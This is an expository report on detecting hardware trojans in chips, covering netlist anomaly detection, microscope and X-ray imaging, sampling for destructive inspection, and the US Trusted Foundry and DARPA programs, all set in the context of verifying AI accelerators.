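Three leading detectors did poorly. HW2VEC detected rare signals in the smallest design but identified the wrong area as the trigger. On the next design, its results for the rarest 1 per cent of signals were no better than chance, and it could not process the four largest. Netwise handled the larger designs but became less sensitive. NetVGE, an earlier detector by the same team, did best, with an accuracy of 49 to 70 per cent, but could not pinpoint the trigger. The main reason is that a trigger and its payload may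 be many gates apart. Following such long paths takes too much memory, and dividing the graph into smaller pieces can cut the connection between trigger and payload.

*ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) presents a method that does not need examples of trojans. The method rewrites the chip's netlist using only two-input AND gates and inversions, and merges identical pieces. A model then learns which connections are typical of that chip and ranks the nodes by how unusual their connections are. An engineer would inspect the most unusual nodes first.

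The largest test design had 9.87 million nodes, 171 of which belonged to trojans. Inspecting the top 10 per cent of the list, or 987,000 nodes, would find about 90 per cent of the trojan nodes and miss 17. That is a large improvement, but it still means inspecting about 6,400 nodes for every trojan node found. Finding one trojan node could lead the engineer to the others, but the engineer would still need an efficient way to dismiss the false alarms. Results on small circuits were uneven. On one, the top 10 per cent of the list contained only 10 per cent of the trojan nodes, the same share that a random selection would contain.

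Popryho and colleagues found that the method's running time grew roughly in line with the size of the design. They suggest that it works better on large designs because oddities stand out against the repeated structures. An accelerator has much repeated structure, but nobody appears to have tried the method on one. The method does not cover changes to the layout or the transistors, so it would not find an A2 trigger or a dopant trojan that a foundry had added.

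Legitimate test circuits can look as unusual as a trojan, so the team recommends removing them before the analysis. That is reasonable for a company checking a supplier's block, but risky for an inspector checking a rival's chip. The hidden access in the ProASIC3 was part of a factory test interface, so removing test circuits might have excluded it from the analysis.

### Access to the rival's files

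ADVERSARIAL assumes that the defender has the complete netlist. Chip companies often receive one when they buy a ready-made block, because they have to fit the block into their own design. An inspector would need the netlist of an entire accelerator, which a competitor could use to copy the product and an intelligence agency could use to look for weaknesses. The inspected state might agree to show it in a sealed room, on a computer that the inspector brings and then leaves behind. The state could also commit to the files beforehand by handing over their hashes.

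The hashes would not prove that the foundry had used those files, since the designer could have sent it a different layout. Tests on the finished chip might miss a trojan in that layout if it had a long enough trigger and drew little enough power. To show that the chip was made from the hashed files, the inspector would have to compare their layout with the silicon itself.

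## Finding trojans by imaging the chip

An inspector can photograph a chip to check whether the silicon matches its layout file. A major advantage over tests and measurements is that a dormant trojan is as visible as an active one, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing a longer trigger.

### Taking a chip apart

The established method of imaging a chip destroys it. The transistors lie on a thick base of plain silicon, with the metal wiring stacked above them. Examiners can grind away the wiring and photograph it layer by layer, which is slow, or they can work through the silicon from the back and photograph only the standard cells.

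Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, imaged chips from the back. They milled away most of the silicon base, dissolved the rest with a chemical and photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope. Each picture covers a tiny area, so a chip takes thousands of them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* shows one of the chips in an image made up of 4,225 pictures.

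Software then stitches the pictures together and lines them up with the layout file. A view from the back is a mirror image, so the software flips it. Small stitching errors also stretched the whole image into a slight trapezoid, so the team corrected the perspective. Once the image matches the layout, the file's coordinates show where every cell should be, and the software can cut out a small picture of each one.

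To find added cells, the team checked the filler cells, which fill gaps in a layout and contain no logic. Working cells have vias, small metal contacts that show up as bright dots, so dots in a supposed filler cell suggest that someone has added a circuit. To find replaced cells, the software compared each cell with another that had the same label in the layout file. If a cell labelled NAND does not look like the other NANDs, an examiner should check it. Where two types of cell looked similar, the software compared only their patterns of dots. The method needs a layout file but no golden chip.

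Images taken from the back of the chip do not show the wiring. They would not reveal an attack that only reroutes wires and leaves every cell unchanged, such as one that swaps adder inputs to make a multiplier age faster.

### Forty planted changes

The team used four chips that Thorben Moos designed and had manufactured during doctoral research. Nobody could add trojans to the finished chips, so a "red team" altered the layout files. It made ten changes at random positions in each file, so that each chip seemed to contain four added cells and six replaced ones. A "blue team" received the altered files and the pictures, without knowing what had changed or where.

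| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

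The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. The three changes it missed were replacements of existing cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Finding every added cell is good evidence that imaging can detect trojans that add digital logic, at least down to 28 nanometres. An A2 trigger in a gap between cells should also be visible, because it would put transistors where the file lists filler.

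The 517 false alarms are few for 3.4 million cells, and an examiner can dismiss many of them at a glance. Dust or debris affected 161 cells. Ruhr University Bochum reports that one speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row on the smallest chip. The researchers expected a clean room and a microscope designed for chips to improve the results.

The main die of an H100 accelerator measures 814 square millimetres, about 850 times the area examined on the 28-nanometre chip. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to image it. Twenty microscopes could finish in about two months. The real time would probably be longer, because the H100's features are much smaller than those of a 28-nanometre chip and would need smaller pixels. Halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels.

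If the die contained 500 million standard cells, the error rate from the 28-nanometre chip would also produce about 120,000 false alarms. One examiner spending a minute on each would need roughly a working year to check them. A government could afford that for a single chip, so cost does not rule out imaging. Missed replacements are a bigger problem, because an attacker would choose replacements that are hard to see.

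Puschner and colleagues assumed that the designer was honest. An inspector who distrusts the designer can still use their method, but learns only whether the chip matches the design file.

### Cells that look alike

The result at 28 nanometres may have been poor because the pictures were too noisy, which better equipment would fix, or because the cells themselves look too similar. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the published pictures to find out which.

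They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias. For each type, they took 50 examples from the pictures, lined them up and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise. They then compared every two types that had the same width but different functions:

similarity = matching vias / all vias in the two cells.

In one example, 12 of the 16 vias in two cells match, so the similarity score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are the same.

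The average similarity was 0.35 at 90 nanometres, 0.373 at 65, 0.37 at 40 and 0.50 at 28. Most cells are still easy to tell apart, and the average matters less than the few most similar pairs. Five pairs scored 1 in the 28-nanometre library, compared with one pair each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. No pair scored 1 in the 65-nanometre library, but its closest pairs scored 0.97.

In nearly all of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. Four of the five pairs at 28 nanometres consist of an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth consists of an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are equal. An attacker can therefore invert a signal by swapping one cell for its lookalike.

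Noise was thus only part of the explanation. Dorschel's team developed a new detection method based on via positions, and it found all 24 cells the red team had replaced, including the three the blue team had missed. It also reduced the false alarms for replaced cells at 28 nanometres from 343 to 91. At 65 nanometres, however, it misclassified bright specks as vias and produced more than 5,000 false alarms. The red team had also chosen its replacements at random. When Dorschel's team tested the five look-alike pairs, the new method missed most of the swaps. It was much more reliable from the sixth pair onwards.

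To show what an attacker could do, the team designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor. One of its circuits normally blocks ordinary programs from using protected functions. Swapping three XNOR gates for XOR gates in a 65-nanometre version, or two inverters for buffers in a 28-nanometre version, gave every program access. The new cells fitted the existing wiring exactly.

The team produced complete layouts for this backdoor and took the appearance of the cells from the published pictures, but did not manufacture the chips. The backdoor has no trigger, so a test program that tried to read protected memory would expose it at once. A version that stayed dormant would need many more swaps. In an accelerator's arithmetic units, a reversed signal would spoil ordinary calculations, and simple tests would probably find it. A circuit that checks permissions or firmware signatures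 would be a better target, because normal work never includes requests that the circuit should reject.

The similarity scores compare only vias, and some pairs that score 1 have other slight differences that an examiner might be able to use. More elaborate imaging could separate some pairs, though Dorschel's team expects little help from photographing the lowest metal layer, because an XOR and an XNOR can have their contacts in the same places. The study covers one library at each size. The team predicts that smaller cells will look even more alike, which is plausible because cells become more regular as they shrink, but they had nothing smaller than 28 nanometres to test. The H100's process is several generations newer than that.

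The remedy requires the designer's cooperation but adds little overhead. Dorschel and colleagues told their design software not to use the nine types of cell that make up the five pairs at 28 nanometres. The overhead was 0.013 per cent in area, 0.047 per cent in timing and 0.022 per cent in power. A foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Finding the look-alikes is a one-time job for each library, and at 28 nanometres it took about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of manual review.

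An inspector could read the layout file and check that the designer had avoided look-alike cells. An agreement could require this of chips that go into replay machines. That requirement would not help with existing accelerators, including those that did the original training, because nobody can redesign them.

### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through silicon, so they can show a chip's wiring without anyone grinding the chip away, but no X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show the smallest structures. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains how ptychography avoids this problem. A narrow beam illuminates a series of overlapping spots on the sample, and a detector records how the X-rays scatter at each one. The overlaps provide enough information for a computer to reconstruct the structure. Turning the sample and repeating the process gives a three-dimensional image.

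The beam has to be intense and coherent, like laser light. The best sources are synchrotrons, large machines that send electrons round a ring at almost the speed of light. Much of the work on chips comes from the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe how their team bought an Intel processor for about $50 and cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide. The team published images of the cylinder's wiring in 2017, with a resolution of about 15 nanometres.

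They had to cut the chip because the X-rays could penetrate only about 30 micrometres, and a whole chip is far too thick when the beam meets it edge-on. In 2019 the team solved this problem by tilting the chip and rotating it about an axis perpendicular to its surface, so that the beam always takes a short, slanting path through it. This geometry is called laminography. The chip still has to be thin, and HEXUS reports that the examiner must polish it down to 20 micrometres. Most of the material removed is bare silicon. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* describes a chip 200 micrometres thick, of which the transistors and wiring occupied only 20.

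In *Chip Scan* (2020), Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues used laminography to compare a 16-nanometre chip with its layout file. Like the red team in Bochum, they altered the file rather than the chip, replacing a small piece of the lowest metal layer with a false pattern. Software found the mismatch automatically. The test shows that the comparison works for wiring, which images taken from the back of the chip don't show, but it covered one small area and a change the team chose.

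The sharpest images so far have a resolution of 4 nanometres. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) explains that a slight wobble in the X-ray beam had blurred earlier images. The researchers replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones, worked out where the beam had been in each, and combined those that matched. Collecting the data took 40 hours for a piece of chip less than 5 micrometres across. A planned upgrade to the synchrotron that produces the beam could in theory reduce that to an hour.

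The upgrade has since taken place. Holler's *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (2026) describes new optics for the X-ray beam and still gives 4 nanometres as the best result on a semiconductor. The Department of Energy's *One Day's Work in an Hour* (2026) reports on an X-ray microscope at Brookhaven National Laboratory that makes a three-dimensional image in about an hour instead of a day, with a resolution finer than 20 nanometres on a microelectronics sample. *BeST* (2026) tests a new reconstruction method on part of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller, which the researchers first thinned from the back.

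None of these experiments scanned an area close to the size of an accelerator. The table extrapolates the published scan times to 814 square millimetres, assuming that time grows in proportion to area.

| Scan | Resolution | Area | Time | Time for an H100 die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminography, overview | 500 nm | 0.3 × 0.3 mm | 30 hours | 31 years |
| Laminography, close-up | 19 nm | Circle 40 µm across | 60 hours | 4,400 years |
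| Burst ptychography | 4 nm | Less than 5 µm across | 40 hours | At least 190,000 years |
| Burst ptychography, projected | 4 nm | Less than 5 µm across | 1 hour | At least 4,700 years |
| Laminography, projected | 50 nm | 1 × 1 mm | 30 hours | 2.8 years |
| Laminography, projected | 250 nm | 1 × 1 cm | 30 hours | 10 days |

The figures for 4 nanometres only indicate scale, since nobody would cut a die into more than 40 million pieces. The laminography projections, from Holler and colleagues and from Levi and Aeppli, assume that better sources and optics will eventually supply 10,000 times as much usable X-ray light. The synchrotron upgrade is expected to provide only part of this increase, about 40-fold according to the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis.

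With the full 10,000-fold gain, a scan of the die at 19 nanometres would take a little over five months. That resolution is still too coarse for the finest wiring in the newest chips, and sharper scans take much longer. Holler and colleagues expected the same gain to improve the resolution from 19 to 2 nanometres in the same scan time, which implies that scan time grows with roughly the fourth power of sharpness, because 9.5<sup>4</sup> is about 8,100. By that rule, scanning the die at 10 nanometres would take nearly six years even with the better source. The microscope from 2019 also can't scan an area larger than 1.2 by 1.2 centimetres, and the H100's die is larger than that.

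Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) accept in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are too slow to inspect chips on a large scale. They plan to save time by exploiting chips' regular, layered structure. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research office, has also funded work on faster chip imaging.

For now, an inspector could make a coarse scan of the chip and then zoom in on selected places. The coarse scan should reveal a substituted die with a different layout, but not a few altered cells. Random close-ups would be unlikely to find a single small trojan, since examining 1 per cent of the area gives about a 1 per cent chance of hitting it. They would work better against a change the foundry had repeated in every arithmetic unit, because imaging one complete unit would be enough to find it. Dopant changes would need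 a separate measurement.

The main attraction of X-rays is that an inspector might examine a chip without destroying it and then use the same chip for a replay. But the inspector would have to take the die out of its package, separate it from its memory and thin it, and Levi and Aeppli mention that heavy exposure to X-rays can deform a chip. Nobody appears to have shown that an accelerator still works after such treatment. Inspectors could instead scan bare dies before packaging, but they would then have to watch the dies until the finished machine was under their control.

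### How many chips to destroy

If imaging destroys the chip, the inspector can examine only a sample and has to rely on the rest being the same. The size of the sample depends on how the attacker worked. Suppose that *m* of *N* chips are altered and the inspector picks *n* at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 10 altered chips among 1,000, the inspector has to destroy 258 for a 95 per cent chance of including one. If 100 were altered, 29 would be enough. If only one was, the inspector would have to destroy 950.

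These numbers apply when an attacker swaps chips after manufacture, at a packaging plant or in transit. If the foundry altered the masks, every chip made from them carries the change, so the inspector needs to image only one, provided that imaging can reveal the change. Several laboratories could also split the work, each examining a different part of the die on its own copy of the chip. However, a foundry could keep a second set of masks for selected orders, so the inspector should wait until the chips for the replay machine arrive and choose the sample from that delivery.

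For accelerators, the microscope time is a greater obstacle than the loss of the chips. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, 258 accelerators cost about $7.7 million, but imaging them all at the speed of the Bochum experiment would take one microscope about 900 years. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) similarly concludes that, for chips in general, screening every part is not feasible because thorough inspection takes specialised facilities, skilled analysts and a lot of time for each device.

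A sensible inspector would therefore image only one or two chips completely, after recording their power use or timing. If those chips are clean, the recordings can serve as a fingerprint to compare the other chips against.

The sampling calculation also assumes that examiners recognise every altered chip they examine. If they had an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising each one, the inspector in the first example would have to destroy about 520 chips instead of 258. Assuming independence is optimistic, because if the alteration replaces one cell with a look-alike, the examiners will miss it in every chip, and a larger sample will not help.

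### Testing the inspectors

Other parties need a way to tell whether the examiners are competent and honest. An examiner could skip the work and report that a chip was clean, or claim to have found a trojan that wasn't there. Destroying the chip during the examination removes much of the evidence that others could use to check the report.

*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the forum of the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, suggests testing examiners with deliberately altered chips. The manufacturer would register every chip in a batch on a public ledger and commit to a secret list of the altered ones. Random numbers from a public source would be used to choose which chips to examine. After the examiners published their results, the manufacturer would reveal the list, and buyers would receive a random selection of the remaining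 chips. Whistleblowers could put down a deposit to have a particular chip examined.

The participants did not work out a complete protocol and were unsure how to settle two kinds of dispute. In the first, the examiner passes a chip that is on the list, either because the examiner missed the change or because the manufacturer never made it. In the second, the examiner flags a chip that is not on the list, and the trojan may be real or the examiner may have invented it. The notes propose doing the analysis in public, like a recount of votes. For rival states, that could mean having both sides' experts in the room while the microscope takes the pictures. If the masks were altered, the experts could also examine another chip from the same batch. If only a single chip was substituted, they would have only the pictures and whatever remained of the die.

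Making altered chips requires a new set of masks, which is expensive for an advanced chip. According to the notes, asking manufacturers to tamper with their own products could also create more opportunities for attack. An altered chip might end up in a machine that someone relies on.

The Bochum team's method of altering the layout file avoids these problems. The inspected state, or preferably a neutral body, could commit to hashes of the original file and of a version with planted changes, then give the examiners only the altered version. Examiners who had not photographed the chip would have nothing to compare the file with. Afterwards, the original file would show which differences were planted, and any other differences would need an explanation.

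Such a test needs many planted changes to be convincing. A laboratory that misses half of all changes still has a 1 in 64 chance of finding six out of six. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent, it would have to find 59 out of 59, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just below 0.05. The planted changes also have to be as subtle as a real attacker's. Dorschel's method found all the Bochum replacements, but a laboratory with the same perfect score could still miss a backdoor made from two look-alike cells.

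## The US Trusted Foundry program

Testing and imaging can reveal tampering in a finished chip. A buyer can also try to prevent tampering by controlling who makes the chip and under what conditions. The US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since 2025) has bought some of its most sensitive chips this way since 2004. It vets the companies and their staff, restricts access to the work and records where each part has been. It then largely assumes that the chip is sound.

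### Why the program began

The Defense Department used to get its classified chips from dedicated factories, such as one run by the NSA, and enough American companies could make the rest. By 2005, the NSA's factory had become obsolete and was too expensive to keep modern, according to *High Performance Microchip Supply*, a report by the Defense Science Board, the department's outside advisers. Chip companies had meanwhile begun to leave manufacturing to specialist foundries, mostly in Asia. Of the most advanced foundries, the board counted only IBM's and possibly Texas Instruments' as still American.

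The board blamed foreign tax breaks and subsidies more than wages. It cited an industry estimate that manufacturing cost only 10 per cent less in China than in the United States, and 7 per cent less in Taiwan. The Defense Department was too small a customer to reverse the trend. Military use made up 1 to 2 per cent of world demand. The department spent at most $300–400 million a year on custom chips, while one new AMD factory in Germany was expected to cost about $2.5 billion.

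The board worried that foreign factories would expose classified designs and give adversaries a chance to insert trojans. It also thought that buyers could not reliably find such changes afterwards, writing that "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication." This was reasonable in 2005 but is now too strong for chips of that era. The Bochum team later used imaging to find all ten planted changes in a chip made at 90 nanometres, which the board had treated as the leading edge. The board's view still holds for current accelerators, since nobody has shown that imaging works as well on their much smaller features.

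The Defense Acquisition University's *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* traces the policy to a strategy of October 2003. Guidance issued in January 2004 started work on a rule requiring the most critical military systems to use only trusted foundries for their custom chips. The same year, the Defense Department and the NSA signed a contract of up to ten years with IBM. Under its "take-or-pay" terms, the government paid in advance for a set amount of manufacturing each year and lost whatever it did not use. IBM employees who did the work needed security clearances, and IBM had to give two years' notice before retiring a process so that weapons makers could stock up on chips made with it.

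The board supported the contract but called it a temporary measure. It wanted a national effort to keep advanced manufacturing in the United States. One member, Thomas Hartwick, dissented, arguing that the Defense Department should not restructure a healthy and profitable industry.

### What accreditation requires

In 2006 the program opened to companies with older processes. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Defense Department agency, accredits each supplier for particular services, such as design, mask making, wafer fabrication, packaging and testing. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence gained by "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" that produce a chip. A trusted source must keep a chain of custody, prevent tampering, protect the chip from reverse engineering and guard against interruptions in supply.

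NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a set of conference slides from a defence industry association, lists the main requirements for suppliers. They need cleared premises and staff, written custody procedures, manufacturing process controls, and systems for managing quality and tracking design versions, and they undergo internal and external audits. According to I-Connect007, a trade publication, DMEA audits the procedures and a separate security agency inspects the site.

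A trusted flow is a series of accredited steps from design to packaging and testing, usually carried out by several companies. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) lists the foundry GlobalFoundries as accredited at its Vermont plant for masks and wafers, but not for packaging or final testing. A customer could send the wafers to a company such as DPA Components International in California, which was accredited for both. Accredited companies also do ordinary commercial work, so customers have to ask for the trusted flow.

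The rule covers chips custom-made or adapted for the military, but not off-the-shelf products, which would include commercial accelerators. The Defense Science Board thought off-the-shelf chips carried less risk if their makers could not tell which ones would end up in weapons. But buying chips anonymously would not protect an inspector from a designer who had altered every copy of a chip.

### Dependence on IBM

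In October 2015, Marie Mak of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described the program's weaknesses to a House subcommittee. Her testimony, *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), reported that the program had 64 accredited suppliers by August 2014. Fifteen besides IBM could fabricate chips, but only IBM offered the leading-edge processes that the military needed. Industry officials said customers made little use of the others. GAO counted any process at 90 nanometres or below as "leading-edge", a generous threshold given that Intel was already selling 14-nanometre processors.

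The Defense Department's strategy dealt with tampering and leaks, but not with the risk of losing its only advanced supplier. The Defense Science Board had warned ten years earlier that the department was handling supply problems only as they arose. In October 2014 IBM announced it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by an Abu Dhabi government fund. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over the loss-making business. The transfer was complete by July 2015, and GAO found no near-term alternative to the services IBM had provided.

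GAO also considered longer-term options, including a government-owned factory, new ways to verify chips and different approaches to manufacturing, all of which had risks or limitations. A later Defense Science Board task force concluded that the department could not afford to maintain its own trusted foundry and recommended a strategy that did not rely only on trust.

GlobalFoundries stayed in the program, so the worst outcome did not happen. Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023) reports that DMEA accredited the company's plant in Malta, New York, including its 12-nanometre process. But GlobalFoundries had been making 12-nanometre chips commercially since 2018, and it stopped developing a 7-nanometre process that same year, so the Defense Department's supplier was no longer pursuing leading-edge manufacturing.

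### From cleared staff to factory data

In *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security*, Lisa Porter (2019), then a senior Defense Department official, called the trusted-foundry model "outdated" because it tied the military to old technology. Porter wanted the department to base its trust in each chip on data about the chip's design and manufacture, regardless of where it was made.

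Porter (2021), who had left the department, told Congress in *Witness Statement* that trusted foundries also gave a false sense of security. Porter compared them to computer networks that have strong outer defences but trust everyone inside. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA files, had a security clearance. If one cleared employee in a thousand secretly worked for an adversary, a plant with 500 cleared employees would have about a 39 per cent chance of employing at least one. With 50 cleared employees, the chance would be about 5 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and a disloyal employee would still need access to the right files or machines, but Dorschel and colleagues argued that one person with access to the layout files could be enough.

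The Defense Department called Porter's alternative "quantifiable assurance". It uses records that modern factories already keep for quality control. An unexplained delay might have given someone a chance to tamper with a batch of wafers, and unusual process settings might mean the foundry treated one customer's wafers differently. Congress asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, to review the method with a panel of 27 experts. In *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, Coleman (2023) concluded that assurance can't be quantified, though analysts can weigh the evidence for it.

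The panel recommended using both approaches:

| | Trusted suppliers | Measured assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for trust | Vetted people and controlled premises | Records from design and manufacture |
| Main protection | Keeping designs secret | Detecting tampering and defects |
| Best suited to | Older plants with more manual work | Highly automated modern plants |
| Maturity in 2023 | Established, down to 12 nanometres | Prototype |
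| Problem for an inspector at a rival's foundry | The rival's government vets the staff | The rival's foundry writes the records |

Coleman's panel found that the Trusted Foundry approach relies on the unverified assumption that good commercial practice keeps chips free of tampering. The panel also thought the program had concentrated on the wrong stage. It rated mask making and wafer fabrication as the least vulnerable stages for advanced chips, and design, packaging and testing as much riskier. This was an expert judgement about an outside adversary attacking a well-run foundry, so it would not apply to a foundry that was helping the inspected state. It still supports the view that a dishonest designer is the bigger danger for an inspector.

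A pilot project showed that measured assurance was possible but cumbersome. Two teams from defence contractors designed three chips for two foundries, and all the participants delivered the data the government had asked for. The pilot exposed previously undetected vulnerabilities. However, the companies compiled much of the data by hand in inconsistent formats, and their reluctance to share trade secrets was a major barrier.

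An earlier project, for a military satellite-navigation chip, had similar trouble. The program needed a manufacturing process that no accredited supplier offered, and getting access to one took more than two years. The contractors then had to hand over their design files, but the files lacked some circuit blocks that belonged to other companies. This limited government laboratories' ability to rebuild the design and check it independently. The Defense Department could not get complete files from its own contractors, and an inspector would find it even harder to get them from a rival.

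DoD policy now accepts alternatives to supplier accreditation. DoD's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) directs officials to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. They can also rely on "evidence-based assurance", which weighs test results, security features and plans for managing other companies' intellectual property, or on other risk-based methods that a senior official has approved.

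### Secure Enclave and the leading edge

In August 2023 the department had no plan to accredit any process more advanced than 12 nanometres. NDIA's 2024 chart of trusted suppliers' processes also stopped there, and nobody appears to have announced a newer accredited process since. (For modern chips, these sizes are names for generations of technology and not actual measurements.)

The government has instead turned to Intel for advanced chips. Albon (2024), in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*, reports that Intel was to receive up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to create manufacturing capacity for the military's advanced chips. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy an $8.9 billion stake in Intel, partly with $3.2 billion already awarded for Secure Enclave. Intel said it would continue to meet its obligations under the program. The stake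 makes Intel less likely to sell its factories as IBM did, but it does not give the government a second supplier of secure advanced chips.

Secure Enclave follows RAMP-C, a prototyping program that ran from 2021 to 2026 and used Intel's 18A process, which is much more advanced than the process used for the H100. Intel says that RAMP-C supported the manufacture and testing of early prototypes for defence companies, and that these customers can now move to Secure Enclave for larger volumes. According to *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* (James, 2026), the program also paid Nvidia to run test chips. A test chip lets a designer try out a process without committing to make a product.

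Outside demand for 18A has grown slowly. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, reports that Intel's chief executive announced the first outside customer on 18 November 2026 without naming it. The customer will use a variant called 18A-P, which has entered risk production, an early stage in which customers accept that the process may still have problems.

### Whether a trusted source can make an accelerator

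No trusted source appears to make a competitive accelerator yet. The most advanced accredited process is of roughly the same generation as the one TSMC used for Nvidia's V100, the leading accelerator of 2017. The V100 has 21 billion transistors, while the H100 fits about 80 billion into almost the same area and does 16-bit matrix arithmetic about eight times as fast. A new 12-nanometre design could improve on the V100, but someone would have to pay for a chip with few commercial customers.

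Slowness alone would not rule out such a chip, because a replay covers only a sample of the training run. If a segment took an hour on H100s, the same number of V100-class chips would need at least eight hours. Rounding is a bigger problem, because a new design would not reproduce the rival's arithmetic exactly unless its makers built it to do so, which would require knowing how the rival's circuits round.

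Intel's 18A process is advanced enough for a competitive accelerator, but nobody appears to have announced one made under Secure Enclave's controls. A trusted flow would also have to cover the imported memory stacks in the package. Making the wafers in the United States is not enough either. TSMC began making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in Arizona in 2025 but sent them to Taiwan for packaging, which breaks Cankaya's rule that chips be fabricated and assembled domestically.

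The program is more useful for the simpler equipment around a replay. A 12-nanometre process is good enough for a processor that checks hashes or compares checkpoints. An American inspector could bring a machine with such a processor and have fairly good reason to trust it.

### Trust on one side only

The inspected state would have no such reason to trust the foundry. An American clearance shows that the American government has vetted an employee, but a Chinese official's main worry might be that the employee was following that government's orders. The custody records and audits have the same limitation, because American agencies and their contractors produce them. At best, therefore, a trusted foundry gives only one of the two states reason to trust the chips. Mutual trust would require both states to observe the manufacture or check the result, as proposals for jointly verified fabrication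 suggest.

China has pursued domestic chip supply for decades. The Defense Science Board quoted a June 2000 State Council document that set the goal of meeting most of the country's chip demand with domestic production. China's closest public counterpart to accreditation is a list of "safe and reliable" products that a state testing centre began publishing in December 2023. The first list covered processors, operating systems and databases, but not accelerators. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the centre requires companies to submit development records and code, and gives weight to how much of the design and production takes place in China.

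Chinese inspectors may be closer than American ones to having a domestic accelerator. SMIC probably makes Huawei's Ascend chips, on a newer process than any that DMEA is known to have accredited. But they would still have to check where each part came from. In 2025 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, reported finding TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of the Ascend 910C. Huawei had announced its own memory that September, for later Ascend models.

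China's inspectors could trust an Ascend machine made entirely in China when replaying an American laboratory's training run. But it would not round numbers the same way as the Nvidia chips the laboratory probably used, and the Americans would want to keep it in a sealed room.

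## DARPA and IARPA research programs

The Trusted Foundry program tries to keep adversaries away from a chip while a factory makes it. In 2007 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the American military, started a program called TRUST in Integrated Circuits, which assumed that adversaries could reach the chip. In *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*, Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008) assume that an adversary can alter the chip and ask whether the buyer can detect the alteration or stop the alteration from working. Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008) describes TRUST as a supplement to the Trusted Foundry, not a replacement. Later programs at DARPA and at IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, pursued both detection and prevention.

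### Comparing a chip with its design

TRUST ran in three one-year phases and covered three problems, described in *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (Collins, 2008). The first was to show that a finished design does everything in its specification and nothing else. Ordinary design software checks only that the required functions are there. Collins suggested processing the same design with tools from different vendors and looking for significant differences. The second problem was to check chips from an untrusted foundry by taking one sample apart, reconstructing its circuit and comparing that with the layout file. The third concerned FPGAs, whose makers may include functions they do not reveal to ordinary customers.

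According to DARPA's *TRUST* page, the program counted finding any change to a chip as a detection, whether or not the change was a working trojan. Examiners therefore did not have to work out what a change was for, but they had to ignore harmless ones, because foundries routinely add or remove bits of metal to make polishing more even.

In the first phase, a team checking a chip from an untrusted foundry had to find 90 per cent of the altered transistors and connections and wrongly flag no more than one in a thousand of the others. The test chip would have 100,000 transistors, and the team could use up to 480 hours of human and machine time. If the team had an independent 90 per cent chance of spotting each altered transistor, a five-transistor trojan would go entirely undetected only once in 100,000 attempts. False alarms are a bigger obstacle, because a rate of one in a thousand means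 about 100 on the test chip but 80 million on an H100.

Later phases had stricter targets, and examiners have become much faster since. The Bochum team covered far more circuitry in about a twelfth of the time, not counting the time spent preparing the chip. DARPA does not appear to have published the teams' scores. Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors* lists contracts with the defence company Raytheon for all three phases, worth $11.9 million, $10.7 million and $10.7 million. Raytheon therefore probably met the targets for the first two phases.

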